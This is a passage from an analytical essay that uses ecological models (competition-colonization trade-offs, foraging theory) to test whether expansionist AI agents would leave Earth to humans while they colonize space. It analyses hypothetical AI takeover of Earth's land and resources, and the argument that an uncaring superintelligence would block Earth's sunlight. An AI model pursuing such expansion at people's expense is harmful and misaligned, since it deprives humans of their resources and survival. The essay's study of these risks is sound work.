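When s = 1, this is the familiar c₂ > c₁²/m. As s falls, the colonizer needs less of a lead. The competitor now has a condition of its own, because it can no longer take every patch it reaches:

c₁ × [m/c₂ + s × (1 − m/c₂)] > m

The expression in square brackets is the fraction of patches open to a rare competitor, which can settle all the empty patches (a fraction m/c₂) and take over a fraction s of the rest. The species coexist if both conditions hold.

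The table applies these conditions to the slow holder and fast colonizer above, with turnover still at 0.01. The holder can now take some of the colonizer's patches, but the colonizer still cannot take any of the holder's. The shares are illustrative.

| Takeover attempts that succeed | Slow holder | Fast colonizer | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 5% | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| 10% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
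| 20% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Both species survive only if between about 4 and 16 percent of takeover attempts succeed. Below that range, the holder cannot replace its losses, so complete pre-emption eliminates it. Above that range, the colonizer loses patches too quickly, so complete displacement eliminates it.

Small differences in how well occupants defend themselves could therefore decide which AI agents survive. An agent that won one takeover attempt in 20 would persist beside a rival that spread four times as fast. If both agreed never to take an occupied patch, the slower agent would gradually disappear.

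Partial pre-emption also limits how much the two species can differ and still coexist, which Calcagno and colleagues call a limit to dissimilarity. In the original model, a colonizer can be too slow to survive alongside the competitor, but never so fast that it eliminates the competitor. With pre-emption, a very fast colonizer can leave so few vacancies that the competitor dies out. For example, if the competitor has a colonization rate of 0.2, a turnover of 0.1 and a takeover success rate of 40 percent, the two species coexist only if the colonizer's rate is between 0.28 and 0.6. A colonizer with a rate of 0.8 would eliminate this competitor, although the two would coexist under full displacement.

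It is less certain how often pre-emption helps species coexist. According to Calcagno and colleagues, it does so when species are not strongly limited in how fast they can colonize, and when a small competitive advantage does not guarantee victory. In Adler's example, two species chosen at random had an 11.5 percent chance of coexisting under the original rules. Cutting the maximum chance of takeover to a tenth raised this to 28.4 percent, but he warned that choosing species in a way that favoured slow colonizers would reverse the result.

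In a rejoinder printed with the commentary, Calcagno and colleagues accepted that nobody knows how colonization rates are distributed in nature, so any choice of "random" species is partly arbitrary. The reason they gave for expecting many fast species is that the best colonizers may also reach a new region first. That would strengthen the benefit of pre-emption. The same guess is reasonable for AI agents in space, since slow ones would take longer to arrive.

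### When the better competitor only usually wins

The original model also assumes that the stronger species always wins, so a species that is 1 percent better takes over patches as readily as one that is ten times better. In *Is space necessary?*, Adler and Mosquera (2000) showed that this assumption, rather than the division of the landscape into patches, allows an unlimited number of species to coexist.

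In their model, all species colonize empty patches equally fast, but stronger competitors have higher death rates. A curve gives the net rate at which one species takes patches from another, depending on the difference between their death rates. Under the strict rule, this curve jumps at zero difference, and a continuous range of species can coexist. If the curve is very smooth, only a limited number of distinct species can coexist.

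The slope of the curve near zero largely determines how many competitors can coexist. Suppose the weakest competitor never dies of natural causes and has filled every patch. A challenger with a death rate of 0.1 can spread only if it takes over patches at a net rate above 0.1. Each further increase in the death rate adds less competitive strength than the last, so no challenger can spread unless the curve starts with a slope greater than one, on a scale where the colonization rate of empty patches is one.

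Adler and Mosquera then simulated 50 evenly spaced strategies for a range of slopes. With one smooth curve, one species survived at slopes below 1, two at slopes up to 1.96, three between about 2 and 2.8, and four or more at steeper slopes. A model without separate patches gave matching conditions.

They argued that real curves are probably smooth, because luck affects contests. The stronger seedling may land on worse soil or arrive a week late, so a slightly stronger seedling wins only slightly more often than its rival. They expected smoothness to matter in trade-offs that involve colonization too, though the numbers might differ.

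This weakens both the idea that a great many species can coexist along the trade-off and the finding by Miller and colleagues that about half of a random pool of species survives, since both rely on a strict ranking. It matters less for two very different species. If humans and expansionist AI agents differed as much as a beech and a birch, luck would rarely change the result. A large group of similar AI agents, each slightly better than the next at winning customers, would be more likely to shrink to a few kinds.

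### Growing fast on new ground

A weak competitor can also survive without arriving first. In the usual model, a stronger competitor takes over at once. In practice, it may need years to grow, and meanwhile new ground is rich in light and nutrients. A species that grows quickly under those conditions can reproduce before the stronger one takes over. Ecologists call this a *successional niche*, and Limberger and Wickham (2011), in *Competition–colonization trade-offs in a ciliate model community*, credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Stephen Pacala and Mark Rees.

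Birch probably benefits from both early arrival and fast growth. To isolate the effect of fast growth, suppose that seeds of both species lie everywhere in a forest, so neither arrives first, and that storms clear 1 percent of the ground each year at random. If birch dominates each clearing for 20 years before beech overtops it, birch dominates the ground cleared in the past 20 years, about 18 percent of the forest. If the storms stopped, birch would lose all of it within 20 years.

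An AI agent that grew quickly on untouched resources might therefore do well at the frontier even if every agent could get there equally fast. Its advantage would last until slower-growing but more efficient rivals caught up. But it would need a continual supply of new resources, and its rivals would still take over what it had built. A successional niche therefore explains how a pioneer persists, but not how any agent keeps separate territory.

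Limberger and Wickham found signs of this pattern in an experiment with six species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim with tiny hairs. To measure colonization, they put 500 individuals of one species into a small basin and connected it by a tube to an empty one. On average, the fastest species took 1.7 days to reach and settle the empty basin, and the slowest took 9.2 days. To measure competition, they grew every species alone and in every possible pair for 56 days.

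The strongest competitor, *Onychodromopsis flexilis*, eventually reduced its rivals' numbers by 64 to 90 percent, but its advantage appeared only late in the experiment. It grew the slowest of the six species, doubling about every two and a half days. *Tachysoma pellionellum* could double in about ten hours. It was one of the weakest competitors by the end, but early on it held back at least one species that later outcompeted it. Stopping the experiment after a week would have produced a different ranking.

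One species eliminated the other in only 4 of 45 trials, even though the eight weeks allowed were many generations for a ciliate. The basic model, by contrast, assumes that replacement is instant.

The experiment did not show a trade-off across the whole group. If anything, better colonizers were slightly better competitors, but the rank correlation of 0.371 could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.468). The slowest colonizer was also the weakest competitor. Six species are too few to rule out a modest trade-off. Some weaker species colonized faster than the strongest one, so the trade-off might still help that subset coexist.

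### Bacteria with an imposed trade-off

The most direct test of the model's dynamics used bacteria on which the experimenters imposed the trade-off. In *Competition colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, Livingston, Matias and colleagues (2012) grew two strains of *Pseudomonas* in 96-well plastic plates, with each well serving as a patch. In preliminary contests, the stronger strain completely eliminated the other within 24 hours in 99 percent of 1,344 wells, and within 48 hours in the rest.

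After each day's growth, the researchers counted the wells that each strain held and used those counts to decide how much of each to transfer to a fresh plate. They diluted the bacteria so heavily that many wells received none of a given strain. They diluted the stronger strain further, which made it a worse colonizer. Because that strain grew more densely, they had to reduce it by 89 percent just to make the two strains equal colonizers. The largest reduction was 99.7 percent.

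Livingston and colleagues ran 14 combinations of handicap and overall dilution, with three copies of each and up to ten transfers. They chose the combinations to cover every outcome the model predicts, from both strains surviving to neither surviving. The dynamics matched the predictions, including the responses to habitat destruction, which they simulated by reducing colonization.

This is good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not that bacteria have a trade-off, because the researchers created the trade-off themselves by pipetting. They also discarded every old plate after each transfer, so no population kept its patch for more than a day. This made turnover as high as possible, a condition that a long-lived asteroid factory would be least likely to meet.

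### Bacteria that colonize by themselves

Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, let two species of bacteria spread on their own through a row of 85 chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre across and connected by narrow corridors. *Escherichia coli* entered at one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at the other, and the researchers recorded both under a microscope for 48 hours. They used 72 of these rows in 24 experiments.

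*E. coli* usually spread first. *P. aeruginosa* followed in a dense front and replaced it in many chambers, and by 12 hours it held about 80 percent of the occupied space. Its share then fell and settled near 65 percent. In well-mixed flasks, *P. aeruginosa* always took over within 36 hours, even if *E. coli* started with ten times as many cells. The two species therefore have a natural colonization–competition trade-off, and *E. coli*, the weaker competitor, lasts longer in a divided landscape than in a flask.

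*E. coli* persisted partly by reaching empty chambers and partly because its early arrivals formed clumps in the corridors. These clumps delayed the stronger species and sometimes kept it out of part of the landscape. In the researchers' computer model, the colonizer still died out when the clumps reduced movement past them by 20 percent, but both species persisted when the reduction was 70 percent.

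The experiment therefore supports partial pre-emption as much as the original trade-off. An early arrival can protect itself by controlling the routes that a stronger rival would use. The protection may not last, though, and two days of coexistence is weak evidence that it would. Waves of *P. aeruginosa* eventually broke through some of the barriers, and Wetherington and colleagues expected the rest to be breached in time.

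The two species also coexisted in long strips without separate chambers, in roughly equal shares. *E. coli* did better there than in the divided landscape. Patches helped create succession and a difference between colonizer and competitor, but both species could last two days without them.

### Organisms that respond to competition

Colonization rates are fixed in the basic model, but animals and microbes can respond to their neighbours. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, measured how quickly three ciliates and a rotifer, a microscopic animal, reached new patches. Two of the species colonized sooner when a competitor was present. One was already a good disperser and the other was the slowest of the group, so a ranking of species measured in isolation might not hold when they live together.

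*Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) models a similar response. The microbes in the model start moving once crowding passes a threshold, as some bacteria do when they detect chemical signals from their neighbours. Moving away from competition makes coexistence easier, and the populations can form patterns such as concentric rings.

This is a better model than a drifting seed for what Schmidhuber, Tipler and others expect of AI. In their accounts, agents leave because opportunities are better elsewhere, much as a bacterium swims away from a crowd. But if the frontier became more crowded than the settled places, the same rule could send agents back.

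### How common the trade-off is

Studies that look for the trade-off in whole groups of species have had mixed results. Cadotte and colleagues (2006) found it in a laboratory assemblage of protozoa and rotifers. They noted that many field studies had failed to detect it, possibly because differences between places hide the trade-off or because it does not exist in the expected form. In their review of earlier work on animals, Limberger and Wickham list five studies that confirmed a trade-off, including the 2006 study, and four that did not.

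The evidence from plants depends heavily on how researchers measure dispersal. Differences in seed size, like those between birch and beech, suggest a trade-off but do not directly test for one. Jakobsson and Eriksson (2003) did test for one in wind-dispersed plants and, as Limberger and Wickham report, found that species whose individual seeds travelled farther were weaker competitors as seedlings. But the relationship disappeared when the measure of dispersal also included the number of seeds per plant. The combined measure is the relevant one for the ecological model, because the number of colonists that reach a patch depends on both how many seeds plants produce and how far those seeds travel.

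A trade-off between species may not apply within them. *Competition–colonisation trade‐offs are found among but not within wind‐dispersed Pinus species* (2022) reports a trade-off between light-seeded and heavy-seeded species in a study of six pines, but not between individuals of the same species. If AI agents were similar, a contrast between two very different designs would not show that improving one design for space had to make it worse on Earth.

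Counting organisms cannot settle the matter either. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that the basic model can reproduce any stable set of abundances, with the species in any competitive order. For each species, they give a formula for the colonization rate that would produce its observed share:

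cᵢ = m / [(1 − A) × (1 − A − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the species' share of patches and A is the combined share of all stronger competitors. Suppose turnover is 0.1, one species holds 50 percent of patches, and another holds 25 percent. If the more common species is the stronger competitor, its colonization rate must be 0.2 and the other's 0.8, as in the earlier example. But if the rarer species is the stronger competitor, a rate of about 0.13 for it and 0.53 for the other produces the same shares. An observer who only counted patches therefore could not tell which species was the better colonizer.

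A good fit to the model is therefore weak evidence for it. Researchers have to measure colonization and competition separately, or watch how the shares change over time. Similarly, if AI companies dominated new markets while older firms kept established ones, that would not prove a trade-off, because many combinations of speed and strength could lead to that division.

The trade-off occurs in some groups of organisms but does not hold generally. It is most plausible where colonizing and competing draw on the same limited resource, such as the food a plant puts into its seeds. Limberger and Wickham suggest that their ciliates lacked a group-wide trade-off because the traits behind the two abilities were not closely linked. Fast growth and good swimming helped a species colonize, while its effect on competitors depended mainly on how much biomass it could sustain in a basin. Yu and Wilson suspected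 that trade-offs between stages of colonization, such as between making many seeds and sending them far, are much more common than trade-offs between colonizing and competing.

Premise 3 therefore cannot rest on biology alone. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to identify some advantage on Earth that an agent must give up to do well in space.

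## Does suitability for the frontier cost an AI agent strength at home?

Kisdi and Geritz (2003) suggest that the trade-off in plants may come from dividing limited resources between roots and reproduction. Premise 3 holds only if an AI agent faces a similar limit that it can't get around.

### From trees to agents

The table gives one way to carry the model's terms over to AI.

| Term in the model | In a wood | For AI agents |
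|---|---|---|
| Patch | A gap with room for one tree | An asteroid, an orbit, a data centre or a market |
| Colonization rate | Gaps that one tree's seeds could fill per year | Sites or markets that one existing site could open per year |
| Turnover | Storms, fires and old age | Breakdowns, expired leases and shutdowns |
| Local contest | Shading out a neighbour | Underbidding, lawsuits, hacking or force |

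The analogy between species and AI agents is inexact in several ways. In *The metacommunity concept*, Leibold, Holyoak and colleagues (2004) distinguish dispersal, or movement between places, from colonization, or establishing a population where there was none. A program can cross the solar system by radio in a few hours, but it can't colonize a place unless a working computer with a power supply is already there. An AI agent's colonization rate therefore depends mostly on how fast it can build or buy machines, and very little on how fast it can copy itself.

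The size of a patch is also unclear. Leibold and colleagues distinguish a microsite, which holds one individual, from a locality, which holds a whole community. The Earth would be a microsite if a single agent had to control all of it, but it has millions of owners, so it looks much more like a locality. Markets are similar. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay that applies competitive exclusion to business, cites VHS driving out Betamax, but also notes that some Western carmakers are surviving Chinese competition in small markets such as vintage sports cars. They keep those markets because their rivals have little interest in them, so their position is much weaker than the beech's.

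Turnover in the basic model covers only losses unrelated to rivals, such as a satellite wrecked by a solar storm. A bankruptcy counts as displacement instead if a competitor caused it.

The most damaging mismatch between the model and AI agents concerns competitive strength. In the model, the occupant of each patch competes alone, regardless of how many other patches its species holds. But an agent with a thousand sites can spend the income from all of them on one contest, so it might lose to a rival of equal size today and beat the same rival after a few decades of growth. Fast colonization then produces competitive strength, and the ranking that the model treats as fixed can reverse.

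### Driven out, or gone elsewhere

Birches disappear from old woodland because beeches displace them, and the beeches later follow them into the clearings. If AI agents behaved the same way, expansionists would survive only by always having newer factories farther out.

Schmidhuber does not expect such a pursuit, since in his speech, as reported by TelecomTV, AIs expand "in a way where humans cannot follow". But the beech's shade also keeps birch out of settled ground, whereas in predictions of a partition between AIs and humans, only the agents' own choice to leave would keep them out.

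Leibold and colleagues describe two kinds of coexistence that help to separate these cases. In *patch dynamics*, species coexist in patches that are all alike through the colonization–competition trade-off. In *species sorting*, each species does best in its own type of patch. If each species can live only in its own type, the metacommunity splits into two independent ones. Claims about AI and space depend on species sorting, which also describes Skellam's plants in their rich and poor habitats.

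Species sorting occurs in nature. Leibold and colleagues cite pond plankton, whose communities closely match local conditions. Even unusually large numbers of plankton arriving from other kinds of ponds have very little influence on the residents. The ponds stay different because the residents are stronger in their own ponds than the newcomers are.

To support a partition, premise 3 would therefore have to say that an agent suited to space does worse on Earth than the agents already there. The matching condition is that the agents on Earth do worse in space. Humans easily meet it because they do badly in a vacuum, but bounded AI systems may not, because having a limited goal doesn't stop them from working in space too.

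Even this version has a gap. A species can persist where it is the weaker competitor if enough immigrants keep arriving from places where it is the stronger one, which Leibold and colleagues call a *mass effect*. Suppose an expansionist's business on Earth is so uncompetitive that it shrinks by 20 percent a year, but the agent adds 100 units a year from its earnings in space. The business settles at 500 units. If the earnings and the subsidy both grow tenfold, it settles at 5,000. Companies sometimes sell at a loss for years to win a market, and an agent with the resources of most of a solar system could afford to do so indefinitely.

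### Machines built for vacuum

Hardware offers the best evidence for a real trade-off. In *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, LessWrong user archeon argues that Earth is a horrible place to build computing infrastructure because of its water, weather, gravity and humans. When a reader objected that the Moon's extreme temperature swings are bad for silicon, archeon agreed but preferred that problem to Earth's problems.

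The complaint about water is odd because many data centres on Earth use it for cooling. In a vacuum, a machine can only radiate its heat away, so a computer built for space would need large radiator panels, which would make it a poor choice on Earth. For example, an ideal flat panel at 27 degrees Celsius radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-megawatt computer would need roughly 1,100 square metres of panel, even if the panel absorbed no sunlight.

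Data centres in orbit can use the same chips as those on the ground, though. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues put one of Google's ordinary data-centre AI chips in a proton beam to imitate the radiation in low orbit. They expected a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium to receive about 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and every other test still ran correctly at 15,000. They estimated that radiation would spoil about one in ten million of a model's answers. They left open how badly such errors would affect training, where an undetected error can corrupt later work.

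Nvidia's system for orbit shows the same division between the computer and its casing. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes it as a modified version of an Earth-based rack, at a third of the size and weight. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the changes include radiation tolerance, materials that hold up in a vacuum, a cable-free design and radiative cooling.

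Machines do face this trade-off, but an agent isn't limited to one machine. It can run on hardware built for space in orbit and on ordinary servers on Earth, whereas a tree can't grow as a birch in clearings and as a beech in shade.

A trade-off might also come from how an agent spends its income. Whatever it spends on new factories, it can't spend on defending old ones or looking after local customers. Among agents of similar size, this would favour the ones that stay put, but only until the fast grower becomes much larger. Suppose two agents each start with an income of 100 units. The bounded one stays at that size and spends half on defence and local service, while the expansionist spends only 5 percent on them and grows by 10 percent a year. After about 24 years, the expansionist spends more on defence and local service than its rival does.

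### One program in both places

Miller and colleagues start from the physical and evolutionary constraints that stop an organism from improving all its abilities at once. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton* describes how, without these constraints, a "Darwinian demon" (an imaginary organism perfectly adapted to everything) would drive every other species extinct. The diversity of life is therefore indirect evidence that trade-offs exist, although the article finds surprisingly little direct evidence. AI has no equivalent record. The field is a few decades old, and the variety of AI systems could reflect the number of companies building them.

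The limited evidence suggests that the same software works both at home and on the frontier. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* reports that a satellite the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 ran Google's Gemma language model on a standard Nvidia processor. In December 2025, engineers used Claude, a general-purpose model, to plan a route of about 400 metres for the Perseverance rover on Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that Claude worked from the same images and data as human planners. Because the planning happened on Earth, this is evidence that general ability helps with a task on the frontier, but not that an AI can maintain itself there.

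Specialization could still make the version of an agent sent to the frontier a weaker competitor, but the agent would lose nothing at home. A probe with little power and mass to spare might carry only a small model, which would probably do badly against a large one in a lawsuit or a price war. The agent could keep running its large model at home.

Copies that are far apart might eventually develop different goals, since a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars and many years to reach another star. In that case it may be wrong to call them one agent. But Earth would still have an expansionist agent, because the copy that stayed behind is already established there and wants to expand as much as the original did.

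### Going without leaving

Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio, TelecomTV reports. A radio transmission sends a copy, so the original keeps running until somebody deletes it. Tipler's forecast that AIs will leave permanently depends on their having to leave one place to reach another, as people do.

Charles Platt made a more careful prediction, recorded in the Elon University database. He expected robots to look for cheap energy and materials with as little regulation as possible, which would lead them to move "some of their operations" off the Earth. Factories in space could then drop their products back to Earth. Large companies usually expand this way, putting mines and factories where costs are low and sales offices where there are customers.

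On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, though hardly anyone wants to exterminate them and many people work to protect them. Humans also want land and wood, and they have cleared the forests where chimpanzees live despite having plenty of territory elsewhere. *But why would the AI kill us* applies the same reasoning to energy. An AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so to be worth harvesting, the biosphere only has to yield more energy than it takes to collect. The post adds that an AI would have reason to watch the Earth even if it had nothing worth collecting, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

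A superintelligent AI would have to prioritize between space and the Earth only if spending on one left less for the other, and going to space is not in itself a reason to leave the Earth. In online arguments about this, some people say the Earth would come first because its resources are easier to reach, and that the AI would use up what people need before it had any reason to look elsewhere. Others reply that with good enough molecular manufacturing, an AI could take 99 percent of the Earth's raw materials and everything else in the solar system, and still leave plenty for everyone now alive. Even if that is physically correct, an AI that could take 99 percent could presumably take the rest, so people's survival would depend on what it wanted rather than on how much there was.

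The point about priorities is slightly oversimplified, because a young agent does have to choose how to divide its resources. Steel used in a rocket can't also be used in a power station. If investing in space yields much more, most of the steel should go there, but usually not all of it, because the best opportunities in any place run out first.

Suppose that an agent's gain from each place rises with the square root of what it invests there, and that the same investment yields ten times as much in space as on Earth. The agent then does best by investing 100 units in space for every unit on Earth, so an agent with 101 units invests one on Earth. Once its resources have grown a thousandfold, it invests 1,000 units on Earth, nearly ten times as much as it originally owned. The Earth's share is still under 1 percent, but the amount matters more than the share to people living there.

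An agent might leave Earth completely if being there were expensive. Companies abandon whole countries over taxes or legal risks, even though they could operate in many countries at once. In the same example, investing on Earth as well as in space adds only about 0.5 to a total gain of 101 at first, so a fixed charge of 1 for operating on Earth would make the agent leave. After its thousandfold growth, investing on Earth would add about 16, and the agent would come back despite the charge. To keep the agent away permanently, the charge would have to grow with it, like a tax on everything it owned anywhere, and somebody would have to be able to collect it.

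### Which local advantages would last

Humans have many advantages on Earth today. They know the planet, own nearly all of it, and trust one another, and machines depend on them. Some of these advantages would disappear if expansionist AI agents became more capable at everything, but others might remain.

As an AI agent became suited to the frontier, it would probably lose its dependence on people first. AI systems still need people to make chips, lay cables and repair power stations, which gives people bargaining power. A colony in the asteroid belt would have to mine, refine, manufacture and repair without them. An agent that could do all that in space could do most of it on Earth too, where air and water are readily available and spare parts don't have to arrive by rocket. So the better an agent suits the frontier, the less it needs people at home, which is the reverse of what premise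 3 claims about these agents.

The advantage of local knowledge also depends on how capable the rival is. A family that has farmed one valley for generations knows things about its soil that no database contains, but a capable newcomer could measure the soil or hire the family. Such knowledge might delay a rival by some years.

Trust is harder to copy. People often prefer a doctor or supplier they know, and a newcomer has to earn a reputation however able it is. A million copies of one AI could build a shared reputation quickly, but they could also lose it quickly, since one copy's misconduct would reflect on all of them. Copying is therefore a real disadvantage in settled places, though it affects bounded AI systems that copy themselves as much as expansionists. Some customers will also always want a human for certain jobs, such as priest or athlete. An AI couldn't win those customers by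 becoming more capable, but they can only pay while they have money or property of their own.

Property depends on institutions. A rich company can't move into a poor family's house, even if it would make better use of the land, because legal ownership doesn't depend on who would use the land best. A partition needs this kind of protection, which doesn't require the weaker party to be good at anything. But someone has to enforce it, and a court's orders bind only those whom the police can overpower or who benefit from obeying. So the law can still work when there is a large gap in skill, but perhaps not when there is an equal gap in force. Property law also doesn't stop owners from selling.

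Two parties might remain useful to each other despite both kinds of gap. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. The post argues that such arrangements can also form between very unequal species, like humans and bees.

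Economists make a similar argument about comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at every task, both can gain from trade when the weaker one specializes in the tasks where its disadvantage is smallest. But this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party keeps its land. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's work is worth 10 units a day to an expansionist agent, while the land that supports that person would be worth 50 as a solar farm. Whenever the land is worth more than the work, as it is here, the agent gains more from taking the land than from employing the person.

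Bounded AI agents may be the best candidates for the role of the strong competitor that stays at home. A limited goal doesn't require limited intelligence, so they could be as capable as any expansionist, and if they held property on Earth, they would have their own reasons to keep its laws working. But an expansionist that grew 10 percent a year in space would be almost 14,000 times larger after a century, while they stayed the same size. Equal skill would not make up for that difference unless defence took thousands of times fewer resources than attack, or the expansionist had little interest in attacking.

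## Would an expansionist leave Earth alone while better resources lie elsewhere?

If most resources lie outside settled places (premise 1) and an expansionist gains more from its effort at the frontier (premise 2), it would go to the frontier first. But it would stay out of settled places only if it had to choose between the two. Ecologists have worked out how an animal facing that choice should decide.

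### When an animal should leave

A blackbird feeding on a berry bush picks more slowly as the easy berries run out, and at some point it would do better to fly to another bush. According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's 1976 *marginal value theorem*, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

The theorem takes only a few lines to prove, as *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) shows. Let g(t) be the food a bird gets from one bush in t minutes, and let t_b be the flying time between bushes. The bird's overall rate of gain is

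R(t) = g(t) / (t_b + t)

R is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t_b + t)

The left side is the bird's current rate of gain at this bush, and the right side is its average rate, R. If a bird picks 10√t berries in t minutes and each flight takes four minutes, its best stay is also four minutes. It gets 20 berries every eight minutes, or 2.5 a minute, and it is still picking 2.5 a minute when it leaves. If the flights took 16 minutes, it should stay for 16 minutes and take 40 berries.

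The bird therefore leaves food behind, but it leaves less when the next bush is farther away. R. A. Cowie found in 1977 that great tits stay longer in a patch when patches are farther apart. An expansionist that foraged like this might abandon the Earth with most of it untouched, as Tipler predicted, but the long trip to the next star would give it a reason to use up more of the solar system first. If it had rivals, the best time to leave would also depend on when they left. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled this for interstellar colonists.

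The theorem assumes that other patches are within reach. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2026) drops that assumption. Its forager knows of only one patch and must gather enough energy there to look for others and get back if it finds none. If it gains energy while feeding as fast as it spends it while travelling, it must feed for two hours before it can search an hour's journey away. One long trip is best when other patches are probably rare, but several trips of increasing length can do better when patches are common or the nearer ones are likely to be richer.

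An AI agent that wanted to reach the asteroids would start in much the same position. Its rockets, chips and electricity would all come from Earth, so it would have to use more of Earth's resources before it could manage without them. Eliassen (2009) points out that the marginal value theorem assumes foragers can judge every patch perfectly. An agent with telescopes would come closer to that than a blackbird does, because it could study the asteroids before leaving.

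### An agent that can be in many places

McNickle and Brown (2014), in *When Michaelis and Menten met Holling*, describe how a plant can be "many foragers at once" by growing roots in several places, so it doesn't have to leave one patch of soil to feed in another. In their version of the theorem, a plant should add roots to a rich patch until the rate of uptake there matches the rate in the surrounding soil. Several species do this, although others hardly respond to rich patches.

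An AI agent with many machines resembles the tree much more than the blackbird. It does best when the last unit it invests in each place earns the same return. If the last unit in Nevada earns 6 percent a year and another unit on the Moon would earn 9 percent, the agent gains by moving a unit from Nevada to the Moon. It should keep moving units until the returns are equal or it has nothing left in Nevada.

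In symbols, let Gᵢ(x) be the agent's gain from investing x units in place i. At the best division of its resources,

Gᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ wherever it invests, and Gᵢ′(0) ≤ λ wherever it does not

Here λ is the return on the agent's last unit, and it is the same everywhere the agent operates. The agent stays out of a place only if the best opportunity there yields no more than λ. As the agent grows and uses up its best opportunities, λ falls, and places it had ignored become worth taking.

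### How long the frontier protects the Earth

Suppose that Earth would return 12 percent a year on what an expansionist invested in taking and using it, but that conflict with the people and bounded agents who hold it lowers that return by 4 percentage points, to 8 percent. The best frontier sites return 20 percent, and each additional site returns a little less, down to nothing for the last one. These numbers, and any derived from them, are illustrative.

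At first the agent invests only in the frontier, which returns 20 percent compared with Earth's 8 percent. It leaves Earth alone for this reason rather than out of goodwill, though people watching it might easily conclude that it was peaceful. Once it has used 60 percent of the frontier, the next site also returns only 8 percent, and from then on the agent invests in both. An agent that started with a millionth of the frontier and reinvested all its income would reach this point in about 68 years.

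| Cost of conflict (points) | Earth's return after conflict | Frontier used before the agent turns to Earth | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 40% | 66 |
| 4 | 8% | 60% | 68 |
| 8 | 4% | 80% | 71 |
| 11 | 1% | 95% | 72 |
| 12 or more | none | all of it | never |

Doubling the cost of conflict from 4 points to 8 protects the Earth for only about two more years, because by then the agent doubles in size about every five years. A larger frontier helps more, but not in proportion to its size. If the frontier were ten times as large and the agent started at the same size, the Earth would gain less than 12 years. A frontier a thousand times as large would add about 35. Distance would eventually slow a real agent down, so these figures are probably too low for a frontier that includes other stars.

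Either of two changes would protect the Earth permanently. Conflict could reduce the agent's return by at least 12 points, so that the agent never gained by it, or returns on the frontier could level off above 8 percent. If they levelled off at 10 percent, for example, the agent would always get a higher return by using its next unit there than on Earth. The second change amounts to premise 4, that the frontier stays open, plus the condition that it stays rich.

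Premises 1 and 2 can establish only that an expansionist would spare Earth for now, because better resources lie elsewhere, not that it would spare Earth permanently.

An expansionist would be less certain to start in space than the example suggests, because returns vary across the Earth. A sunny desert with few residents, or a struggling power company whose owners are keen to sell, might return 25 percent without any conflict. An expansionist would want those before an asteroid, though the middle of Paris might never be worth the conflict. If rockets were so expensive that the first sites in space returned only 5 percent, the agent would also start on Earth. And it would probably lose less in conflicts as it became stronger.

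### A gap for sunlight

An agent in the example has to come to the Earth to do harm there, but a machine between the Earth and the Sun can block the sunlight people depend on without landing. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, arguing against the claim that the size of the solar system makes people safe. He imagined superintelligent AI surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that catch its light, and calculated how much light it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth.

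The Earth's share of the Sun's light, given earlier as one part in 2.2 billion, is the area of a disc with the Earth's radius, r, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

This comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a gap would cost the owner of the shell that fraction of its income.

When Yudkowsky was writing, the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but his wealth gives him no reason to do so. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people would do slightly better by closing the gap in its solar collectors that lets sunlight reach Earth. *But why would the AI kill us* notes that the biosphere would then freeze.

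Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farming takes far more light than this because crops store very little of what falls on them, but it still needs only part of the Earth's supply. The size of the solar system matters only to an AI that cares slightly about people, and would spare them if that took a small share of its resources but not if it took a large one.

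The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair to the other side. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him more than $600 billion, so even a generous billionaire has to refuse most strangers. But there is only one Earth, and its inhabitants are asking to keep something they already have. A closer comparison might be a developer who buys a valley with one old cottage in it, whose owner still lives there. Many developers would build around the cottage because of the law, bad publicity, or some sympathy for the owner. The size of the valley would make this easier, but it wouldn't be the reason. So Yudkowsky is still right on the narrower point that anyone who expects an AI to leave the gap has to explain why it would.

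### Whether trade supplies a reason

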